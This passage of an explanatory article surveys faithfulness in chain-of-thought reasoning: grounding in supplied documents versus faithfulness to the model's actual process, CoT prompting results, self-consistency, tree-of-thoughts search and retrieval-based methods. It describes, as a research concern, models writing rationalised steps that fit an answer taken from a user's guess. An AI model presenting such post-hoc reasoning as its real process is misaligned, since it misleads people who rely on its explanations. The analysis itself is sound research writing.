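# Is chain-of-thought reasoning faithful to the text a model is given?

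## What does it mean for reasoning to be faithful to a text?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language before it gives an answer. People often give the model a document, such as a contract, a research paper or a handful of search results, and ask a question about it. The model then writes steps that look like a reading of the document. Researchers use the word "faithful" for two different properties of these steps. A step is faithful to the document if the document supports it, and faithful to the model if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A step can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that the step is true.

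### Two sources for every claim

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe text generation as a loop. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The loop continues until a special token ends the response. The text that starts the loop is the prompt. If the prompt is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the sequence, it does the same for "Darwin".

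The name Darwin comes from the model's parameters, since nothing in that prompt mentions him. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and each error changes the parameters slightly. A great deal of information about the world ends up stored in them. This is usually called parametric knowledge, and in everyday language it can fairly be called memory.

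The probability of each next token depends on the tokens so far and on the model's parameters, so when the prompt includes a document, a claim can come from the document or from training. If the model writes that a treaty took effect in 1994, the date may come from either source or from both, and the sentence looks the same in every case. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so a date recalled from training in the first step is in the input alongside the document by the second.

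A chain of thought (CoT) is the set of intermediate steps a model writes, and a reasoning trace is the whole sequence of steps for one question. A model may write a CoT because the prompt asks for it. Reasoning models write one by default, and Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* that their traces often span many steps. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes as rewarding a model's desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Training for reasoning tends to use tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics. In its basic form, this training therefore rewards right answers and does not compare the steps with any document.

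In retrieval, a program searches the web or a company's files and adds what it finds to the model's input. The retrieved passages are then supplied text like any other.

On ordinary questions, the text and the model's prior leanings mostly favour the same answer, so a correct answer reveals little about which one it came from. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with questions about scientific papers in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. To separate the two sources, they created counterfactual documents by changing one decisive fact in a document, along with any mentions that depend on it, so that the text supports a different answer.

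### Support from the text

The most exact definition of the first property comes from Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning traces with a label on every step. Take a set of reference passages *R* = {r₁, …, rₖ}, a question *q*, and the trace *S* = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) that a model writes when given *R* and *q*. A step sᵢ is grounded if every claim it introduces either has direct support in *R* or follows by valid deduction from *R* alone. The deduction may join facts from separate passages, or apply a rule that the text lays down. A step that contradicts the text, makes something up, or adds a claim the text does not support is ungrounded. (Pham and colleagues write "context-faithful" where this says "grounded".)

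A single date that the text doesn't support makes a step ungrounded, even if the rest of the step is accurate. Outside knowledge doesn't count as support, even when it is correct. Each step is labeled separately, so a trace can reach the right answer with four grounded steps and an ungrounded fifth.

The idea is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called any stretch of a summary a hallucination if the article did not support it, with paraphrases and sound inferences exempt. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material that is in the article. An extrinsic one brings in material that is not there at all. They also gave a name to an awkward third possibility, the factual hallucination, which is true but missing from the source.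 One article reported that the politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and never gave the year of the election. A system's summary put it in 2016, which was right. (The same summary called him "Zac Goldwin", which was not.)

Maynez and colleagues thought an addition like that "2016" was not a fault if it was true and improved the summary, though they conceded that the field had no consensus. Their own results gave little support for tolerating such additions, since more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. That rate comes from 2020 systems and is not evidence about current models, but the disagreement remains. Someone who wants a contract summarised has little use for what the model learned about other contracts in training, while someone asking a general question with a search result attached may well want the model to use its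 background knowledge.

The other hard case is a text that does not contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) holds that a faithful model should then abstain. On that view, a model that answers correctly from memory is still unfaithful to the text.

### What led to the answer

The second property, process faithfulness, comes from research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they trace this sense of "faithful" to a 1985 paper. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation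 is persuasive but unrelated to how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

A chain of thought can fail in this way. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trace, which can read equally well. One takes part in the model's computation. The other is a rationalisation, in which the model produces steps to fit an answer that something else has already settled.

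Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge process faithfulness by reading an explanation. People who need the explanation don't already understand how the model works, so they can only assess how plausible it sounds. They also argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where it diverges from the model's behaviour. Six years later, researchers still have no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes a collection of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls their validation an open problem.

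### The tower that opened in 1899

Suppose, as an invented example, that the supplied text says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. (It opened in 1889, so this is a counterfactual document with one digit changed.) The model is asked how many years passed between the opening and the Paris exhibition of 1900. The answer is 1 if the model uses the text and 11 if it uses the date it remembers. In two of the four cases below, the prompt also includes the user's guess at the answer.

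| Trace | What the model writes | What led to the answer | Grounded? | Process-faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tower opened in 1899. 1900 − 1899 = 1. The answer is 1. | The model took the date from the text and subtracted. | Yes | Yes |
| B | The same words as A | The model adopted the user's guess of 1 and wrote steps to fit. | Yes | No |
| C | The tower opened in 1889. 1900 − 1889 = 11. The answer is 11. | The model took the date from memory and subtracted. | No | Yes |
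| D | The same words as C | The model adopted the user's guess of 11 and wrote steps to fit. | No | No |

A reader with the document can tell A from C because the dates differ. Telling A from B takes an experiment, such as removing the user's guess and seeing whether the answer changes, because nothing on the page distinguishes them. So even a perfect check of every step against the document establishes grounding but not process faithfulness.

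Sometimes the mismatch is visible. A model could write the two steps of trace A and then answer 11. The steps are grounded, but the answer is not, and the steps plainly did not produce it. Faithfulness can also be partial. If the first sentence of trace C were changed to "According to the text, the tower opened in 1889," the trace would still accurately report the subtraction that led to the answer, but it would now misreport where the date came from.

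Faithfulness to a text is different from factuality. A claim is factual if it matches the world, whatever the supplied text says, so traces A and B are wrong and C and D are right. Maynez and colleagues would call trace C a factual hallucination because it is correct but not supported by the text. C gives the better answer to a question about history, but it fails if the question is whether the model used the document.

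Logical validity is also a separate property. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They point out that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. For grounding, the relevant sense of validity is whether a conclusion follows from its premises. All four traces are valid in this sense, since each answer follows from the date before it. Had the model written "1900 − 1899 = 2", its first step would be grounded and its second would not, because 2 does not follow from anything in the text. Grounding therefore requires both a valid inference and premises that come from the document.

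Trace A is arguably not ideal behaviour. A well-informed assistant would write something like "The text gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889." Many users would welcome that correction, but the step is ungrounded under the definition in *GRACE* because its second half has no support in *R*. This seems a good reason to use grounding as the standard for reading what a document says, and to judge the correction of the document's errors separately. For some jobs, people clearly want the strict standard. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of legal summaries, which have to convey what the legal documents contain without distortion.

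### One phrase with two meanings

Researchers use "contextual faithfulness" in two senses. Si and colleagues use it in their title to mean support by the supplied text. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the dependence of the answer on the written steps. The "context" in this second sense is the chain of thought, which is part of the model's input by the time it answers. Experimenters measure this dependence by deleting or corrupting a step and checking whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the second usage and extends it to changes in the input, such as planted hints.

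A trace can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Trace B is contextually faithful in the first sense because the text supports every step. It is not faithful in the second sense because the answer came from the user's guess, so the model still answers 1 if an experimenter corrupts the date in the steps. The text contradicts Trace C, but the trace is faithful in the second sense if changing 1889 to 1879 in the steps changes the answer to 21. A high score for "contextual faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers compared the steps with the document or the answer with the steps.

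Even the second sense falls short of process faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues object that deleting a step from the context does not delete the knowledge from the model. If "1889" is deleted from trace C, the model may recall the date again and still answer 11. The test would then count the step as unused, although the model relied on that fact. With trace A, the model can presumably also recover 1899 by rereading the document. They therefore propose altering the model's parameters to remove the information in a step, then checking whether the answer changes. They call what this measures "parametric faithfulness". The term is easy to misread, because research on documents uses "parametric knowledge" for stored knowledge that can lead a model to depart from the text. Here, a step is parametrically faithful if it matches what the model has stored, so trace C could qualify while contradicting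 the document.

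## What was chain-of-thought prompting meant to achieve?

Chain-of-thought prompting was meant to help language models solve more multi-step problems. At the start of 2022, large models could do many tasks given only a few examples, but they were poor at school arithmetic, and making them larger often barely helped. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy that changed only the prompt.

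In ordinary few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples, each a question followed by its answer, and then the new question. Wei and colleagues added worked steps between each example's question and answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The standard version gives only the answer, 11, while the new version first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard example, but after the worked one it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of the five arithmetic benchmarks.

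### Earlier and simpler versions

The idea of getting a model to write out steps predates chain-of-thought prompting. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written solutions and trained a model to produce the solution before it chose an answer. They called this a "more faithful representation" of the steps than the after-the-fact explanations of other systems. This claim about process faithfulness had some basis, because their model generated a small program whose instructions could calculate the numbers in the solution and look up the matching answer option. A language model writing ordinary prose generates no such program, and its steps can come before an answer without causing it, as trace B in the tower example shows.

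*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explained why writing out steps might help. A model has a fixed number of layers, so when it must answer at once, it can't do more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. A "scratchpad" lets the model write intermediate results first, such as the carried digits in a long addition. Harder problems then get more computation, and the results so far stay in the input where the model can use them. With four examples in the prompt, a large model evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad. A smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) on the task was correct 31.8% of the time without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one.

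Training of this kind needs a large stock of written solutions, which are expensive to produce, whereas Wei and colleagues needed eight. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used none in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model reached 48.7% with eight worked examples.

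### Four advantages and a hedge

Wei and colleagues listed four advantages of chain-of-thought prompting. Breaking a problem into steps lets the model use more computation on harder problems, much as Nye and colleagues had argued. The steps provide "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". The method could in principle apply to any task that people can solve through language. It needs only a few examples in the prompt to work on a large off-the-shelf model.

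Of the benefits Wei and colleagues claimed for chain-of-thought prompting, only the window it offers into the model's behaviour has much to do with faithfulness. They wrote cautiously that the steps suggest how the model "might have arrived at a particular answer" and give a developer somewhere to look when the answer is wrong. They acknowledged that fully characterising the computations behind an answer was still an open question. In an appendix, they contrasted the method with research on explanations and wrote that here "interpretability is just a side effect". They also left open whether the network was "reasoning" at all.

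Wei and Zhou (2022) put the idea more informally in a blog post, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, writing that the generated steps would "mimic an intuitive thought process".

### Where the steps helped

The experiments covered arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol manipulation. The largest model was Google's PaLM 540B, with 540 billion parameters. These are some of its scores.

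| Benchmark | Task | Standard prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Multi-step word problems | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| SVAMP | Word problems with varied structures | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 25.2% | 35.8% |
| SingleOp | One-step word problems | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CSQA | Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that take several facts | 68.6% | 77.8% |
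| Date Understanding | Working out a date from a short description | 49.0% | 65.3% |
| Sports Understanding | Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 80.5% | 95.4% |

The main result was on GSM8K, where the previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on a large training set and paired with a second model that ranked its solutions. PaLM scored slightly higher with a chain-of-thought prompt containing eight examples. Chain-of-thought prompting brought no gain on one-step problems, and GPT-3's accuracy on them fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

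The commonsense results were mixed. In the body of their paper, Wei and colleagues compare PaLM's 75.6% on StrategyQA with 69.4%, the best earlier result, which came from a different system. The table compares each model with itself under standard prompting, which better shows what the steps added. Its figures come from the appendix, where PaLM's StrategyQA score is slightly higher than in the body. With steps, PaLM's score on CSQA hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues also found no commonsense gain from their one-line prompt.

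Wei and colleagues called the symbolic tasks toy problems. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". Worked steps raised PaLM's accuracy from 7.6% to almost 100%. With worked steps, it got 63% on four-word names when the examples contained only two-word names, while standard prompting failed. In the other task, the model tracks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. PaLM could already do this without steps when there were as many people as in the examples.

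Chain-of-thought prompting helped small models little or made them worse. With it, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K and from 54.1% to 46.8% on StrategyQA. The method hurt most models below about 10 billion parameters and generally began to help at around 100 billion. Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, so even in the original experiments a model could imitate the style of step-by-step reasoning without reasoning soundly.

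### Why the steps helped

Wei and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, to find out which part of chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, where accuracy was 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The first test cut the worked steps down to an equation. Accuracy was 5.4%, so writing down the calculation did not by itself explain the gain. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. With only an equation to write, the model produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The equation actually equals 9, which is the right answer, but only by coincidence, because it takes 25% of the minutes instead of adding 25% to the points. With sentences, the model worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and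 added them to the first 4. Equations alone did help on easier problem sets, where a model can read the sum more or less directly off the question.

Another possibility was that any extra tokens would help, because each one adds computation. To test this, the researchers had the model write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The model scored 6.4%. Extra computation was not enough by itself, at least for a model with no training in how to use the dots.

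The remaining ablation put the steps after the answer. The worked examples did not help in this position, and accuracy was 6.1%. They should have helped if their only benefit was to help the model access relevant knowledge. On the last-letter task, LaMDA scored 77.5% with the steps first and 0.0% with the answer first.

Of the three experiments, this one bears most directly on process faithfulness. It is good evidence that the answers depended on the steps, in the sense Tutek and colleagues call contextual faithfulness. But it concerns averages, on tasks the model mostly couldn't do without steps. It does not establish that a particular trace led to its answer, especially on a question the model could have answered directly. It also doesn't rule out recall as part of the benefit, since a fact the model recalls after answering comes too late to help.

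The exact wording of the examples mattered less. When three of the researchers each wrote their own steps for the same problems, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%. Scores on the coin task varied more, from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer.

### Reading a hundred traces

A right answer can follow from bad steps, so Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces by hand, chosen at random from the GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly. Nearly all were logically and mathematically sound. In the body of the paper, they report that two traces reached the right answer by coincidence, but in the appendix they report only one. In the example they print, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim and another third go into a cave. The model calculates that each third is 12 penguins and then answers 12, which is the number still sunbathing, but it never subtracts the penguins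 that left.

They also read 50 traces with wrong answers. In 8% the only fault was a calculation error, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise correct solution, and in 22% a single step was missing. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the problem.

The first result is encouraging but limited, because LaMDA solved only about one problem in seven and the finding of sound steps applies only to those successes. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that it is hard to get a GSM8K problem right by luck, while bad reasoning can much more easily lead to the right answer on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. The commonsense benchmarks in the table use these easier formats, and Wei and colleagues left checking those traces to future work. They were also checking only whether the steps were correct. By Jacovi and Goldberg's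 argument, reading the steps could not have shown whether they had produced the answer.

### No document to be faithful to

Most of the inputs in these experiments were either short, self-contained problems or questions that required background knowledge. None of the experiments gave the model a long document and tested whether it kept to the text.

A word problem is a short text supplied to the model, and some of the errors that Wei and colleagues found were misreadings of it. In one problem, Jill coaches cheerleading for 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $30 an hour. The trace calculates her yearly hours as 15 × 30, using her hourly pay in place of the number of weeks. That step would be ungrounded under the definition in *GRACE*. But Wei and colleagues sorted errors by what it would take to fix the solution, and did not check whether the text supported each step. Problems of two or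 three sentences are also easy to read, so they provide little evidence of how a model would cope with a forty-page contract.

The commonsense questions call for almost the opposite of grounding, because the model has to use facts that the question doesn't contain. One worked example asks whether a pear would sink in water. The steps state that a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than that of water, so it would float. The question doesn't give that density, so the example encourages the model to bring in outside facts when it answers the next question. Wei and colleagues used StrategyQA's questions without any passages, which was a sensible way to test background knowledge. But if the model also brings in outside facts when it answers a question about a document, it will write ungrounded steps.

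Wei and colleagues did not claim that the steps would be reliable. They listed as a limitation that nothing guarantees correct reasoning paths, and they wrote in the paper's checklist that "we do not suggest using such chains of thought in a factual manner". In the appendix, they cite the summarisation study by Maynez and colleagues and describe making generated text more factual "with respect to context and world knowledge" as an open problem. Making text factual with respect to context is close to grounding it in the text the model is given.

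### From prompt to training

The Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced the same year, was an early move towards training. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe how a model writes steps in response to a prompt and its developers then fine-tune it on the steps that led to correct answers. Reasoning models took this kind of training much further. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for putting the steps between the right markers, but placed no constraint on the content of the steps. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from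 15.6% to 77.9%.

For models like these, worked examples are mostly unnecessary and can make results worse. DeepSeek-AI found that they consistently lowered R1's performance. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that the examples mainly set the format of the answer for recent strong models, although some weaker and older models still reasoned better with them. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K. It solved 83.8% of the problems when given only the problem, and at most 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset.

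## How does tree-of-thoughts search work, and does it ever look outside the model?

In tree of thoughts (ToT), a language model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and a search algorithm decides which to extend. The original version never looks outside the model. The same model writes and rates the steps, and the program around it adds no facts. Other methods retrieve text while the model is reasoning, and some recent systems do this within a tree search.

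*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) aimed to fix a weakness in how language models write: they add tokens from left to right, so they commit to the opening of a solution before comparing it with alternatives. One of the paper's tests was Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first step, which can be as short as "4 + 9". *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the same weakness in search terms, calling a prompted chain greedy because it follows a single path and carries an early error through to the end.

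Yao and colleagues based tree-of-thoughts search on the work of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began describing problem solving as search in the 1950s. In the tree being searched, each node is a partial solution and each branch is a way to change it. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, help the solver choose a branch. A chain of thought is one path through such a tree. It does not try other continuations at any step, and it has no procedure for looking ahead or going back.

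### Voting over many chains

A year earlier, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler remedy. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the method takes the most common final answer. The idea is that several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to end in different wrong answers.

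With 40 chains per question, the method raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the chain's probability under the model, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

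Voting needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also ignores the steps in each chain. In the tower example, if most chains take 1889 from memory, the vote returns 11 no matter how clearly the supplied text says 1899. Agreement between chains is some evidence that an answer is right, but not that it came from the document.

Yao and colleagues also objected that the chains are compared only after all of them have finished. Tree-of-thoughts search instead compares alternatives at each step.

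### The four parts of the search

Tree of thoughts treats a partial solution as a state, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], where x is the problem as the user gave it and each z is an intermediate step, called a "thought". To apply the method to a task, someone has to decide how to divide the work into thoughts, how to generate and evaluate them, and how to search.

What counts as a thought depends on the task. It is one equation in Game of 24, one word in a crossword and a short plan in a writing task. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates (a whole book would be too long to write well in one go) and large enough for the model to judge whether it helps solve the problem (a single token would be too small). In these experiments, the researchers rather than the model decided how to divide each task into thoughts.

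The generator, G(p_θ, s, k), uses the language model p_θ, with parameters θ, to produce k candidates for the next thought. For long thoughts such as plans, the model writes each candidate independently. For short ones, independent attempts would often repeat each other, so the model lists different candidates in response to a single prompt.

The evaluator, V(p_θ, S), rates a set S of states. It can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare several states and vote for the best. ToT's new step was to ask the language model, in words, how good a state looks. The chess computer Deep Blue used heuristics that people had programmed, and AlphaGo learned its heuristics from data. Yao and colleagues expected the language model's ratings to help on the whole, but not to be perfect.

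Two standard algorithms then do the searching. Breadth-first search starts from S₀ = {x} and repeats two operations at each step t:

S′ₜ = { [s, z] : s ∈ Sₜ₋₁, z ∈ G(p_θ, s, k) }

Sₜ = the b states in S′ₜ that V rates highest

Breadth-first search extends every state it has kept by every candidate thought, then keeps the best b of the results. After the last step, the model writes its output from the top-rated state. Depth-first search instead follows the most promising candidate as far as it can. When a state's rating is at or below a threshold, the program abandons everything beneath that state, returns to its parent and tries the next candidate. Only depth-first search backtracks, because breadth-first search never returns to a state it has discarded.

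### Solving 4 9 10 13

Yao and colleagues give the example of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, with the solution (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. ToT reaches this solution in three thoughts, each an equation that replaces two numbers with one. The settings below are theirs, but the rejected candidates are illustrations.

1. The program sends the model the four numbers and asks for possible next steps. The model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It might also propose 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
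2. The program asks the model three times about each candidate whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 gives 24, so a good evaluator answers "impossible". For 4, 4 and 10 it should answer "sure" or at least "maybe". The program keeps the five best candidates.
3. The model now extends each of the five. From 4, 4 and 10 it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. The evaluator can confirm that 4 × 6 = 24. Nothing makes 24 from 8 and 10.
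4. The last thought is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model combines the three equations into one expression.

A chain of thought that started with 4 + 9 would already have failed, but in the tree the same mistake spoils only one of several candidates.

### What the search gained in 2023

The experiments used GPT-4 in May 2023, so the scores are not a guide to current models. The Game of 24 test set was 100 of the harder puzzles in a collection that a website had ranked by how long people took to solve them.

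| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| ToT, keeping 1 state per step | 45% |
| ToT, keeping 5 states per step | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is right, which is a generous standard. Those 100 chains took about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle and ToT took about 5,500, so the advantage did not come from writing more text. (ToT still cost more, at $0.74 a puzzle against $0.47.)

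The version that keeps only one state at a time still scores 45%, eleven times as high as an ordinary chain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from proposing several steps and rating them before choosing one. Some of it may also come from the people who divided the puzzle into steps for the model.

Proposing good steps was harder than rating them. When GPT-3.5, a weaker model, did both, the success rate fell to 19%. The rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31% when the roles were reversed.

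In the creative writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. With ToT, it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the passages for coherence, and the average score out of 10 was 6.93 for chain of thought, 7.56 for ToT and 7.67 when the model simply revised a direct answer. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the researchers preferred the ToT passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times.

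Crosswords needed a deeper search. On 20 five-by-five puzzles, chain of thought got 15.6% of the words right, while ToT got 60% and fully solved 4 puzzles. Yao and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. Without pruning, it fell to 41.5%, although the unpruned search found three solutions that the full version missed. The full version also did not always output the best board it had visited. If it had, it would have solved 7 puzzles.

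The gains on established benchmarks were small. With a simple version of ToT that needed no examples, GPT-4 went from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Each test had 100 questions, so the StrategyQA gain was one question. Yao and colleagues explained that GPT-4 was already good at both, and that the bottleneck on StrategyQA is "external knowledge, not reasoning". Searching over the model's own thoughts cannot supply facts the model does not have.

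### Where the facts come from

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes ToT as an external control algorithm that calls the model repeatedly with different prompts. The algorithm is external only in that it is ordinary code running outside the neural network. It keeps the list of states, sorts them by rating and reformats them for the next prompt. In crosswords, the code turns the words already on the board into letter patterns for the remaining clues. Every claim about which words exist, or which plan makes sense, comes from the model's parameters or the problem statement.

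In the crossword experiment, one puzzle contained "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda". The program abandons any branch that GPT-4 rates "impossible", so a mistake like this can make it discard a correct one. Asking GPT-4 again would probably not have helped, because the word was missing from its knowledge and it had no access to a dictionary. Yao and colleagues noted that retrieval or web access could help in such cases, but they deliberately left it out because specialised systems with large-scale retrieval could already solve crosswords, and they wanted to find out how far a model could get on its own.

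None of the tasks in the ToT paper supplied a document to read. If someone used ToT to answer questions about a contract, the contract would be part of the input x. Since every state includes x, the model could be given the contract whenever it proposed or rated a step. But the code determines how much of each state the model receives, and in Game of 24 it passes on only the remaining numbers. The puzzle requires nothing else, but cutting down a contract in the same way could remove the clause that settles the question.

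Even with the whole document in every prompt, no part of the algorithm compares a thought with the text. The evaluator rates how promising a state looks, and a confident claim from memory can score very well. Suppose the candidates in the tower example are "The tower opened in 1899" and "The tower opened in 1889". A model that learned the real date in training may well rate the second higher, and the search would then keep it and discard the step grounded in the document.

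A different prompt could change this by having the evaluator check whether the passage states or implies each new thought. The evaluator would then be a model judge of grounding, meaning a language model that labels whether a step has support. The framework allows this because each of its parts is replaceable. But the 2023 experiments did not try it, and the judge would still share the blind spots of the model that wrote the step.

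### A tree of paragraphs

Yao and colleagues contrast their method with *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023), in which the search tree branches over external paragraphs instead of the model's own thoughts. The question is the root. At each level, the program tries several paragraphs, and the model writes one reasoning step for each, with that paragraph in its prompt. A path through the tree is therefore a chain of reasoning steps, each paired with a paragraph.

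To rank the steps, the program measures how much the paragraph contributed. Let nll be the average negative log-likelihood of a step, which is low when the model finds the step probable. For a step S, a question Q and a paragraph P:

Δ_P = nll(S given Q and P) − nll(S given Q)

Δ_Q = nll(S given Q and P) − nll(S given P)

A negative Δ_P means the paragraph made the step more probable, and a negative Δ_Q means the question did. The program extends the chain with the lowest sum, which favours steps that use the paragraph and stay on the subject. An earlier version ranked chains by probability alone, but the model could get a good score by copying phrases from a paragraph, and it then drifted into irrelevant arguments.

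One of their questions is whether the members of The Police could make lawful arrests. The model names the members when given a paragraph about them, then writes that they are not police officers when given one about the band, and concludes that they could not make lawful arrests when given one about who may arrest people. The chain is sensible, but the paragraph about the band probably doesn't state that its members are not police officers. A paragraph can make a step more probable without fully supporting it, so Δ_P measures influence and not grounding as *GRACE* defines it.

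The experiment used OPT-175B, which was not trained to follow instructions, on 918 StrategyQA questions for which the dataset has complete evidence. Chain of thought got 60.1% right and the paragraph search got 66.4%. With the necessary facts in its prompt, the model got about 81%, so the search achieved less than a third of the improvement possible with good evidence. When Schlag and colleagues asked the model whether a paragraph was relevant, its yes-or-no answers were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. When they instead ranked 100 paragraphs by the probability the model gave the question after each one, a relevant paragraph came first in 79% of cases. A rating in words, which ToT relies on, can evidently miss information that the model's probabilities contain, at least in a model of that generation.

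### Steps that look things up

Several of the researchers behind ToT had already built a method that gets information from outside the model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM 540B to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is reasoning text, such as a decision to look up a particular film. An action is a command that a program carries out, and the observation is the text that comes back. The model could search Wikipedia for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer. Each observation becomes part of the prompt, so the model can use it in its next thought.

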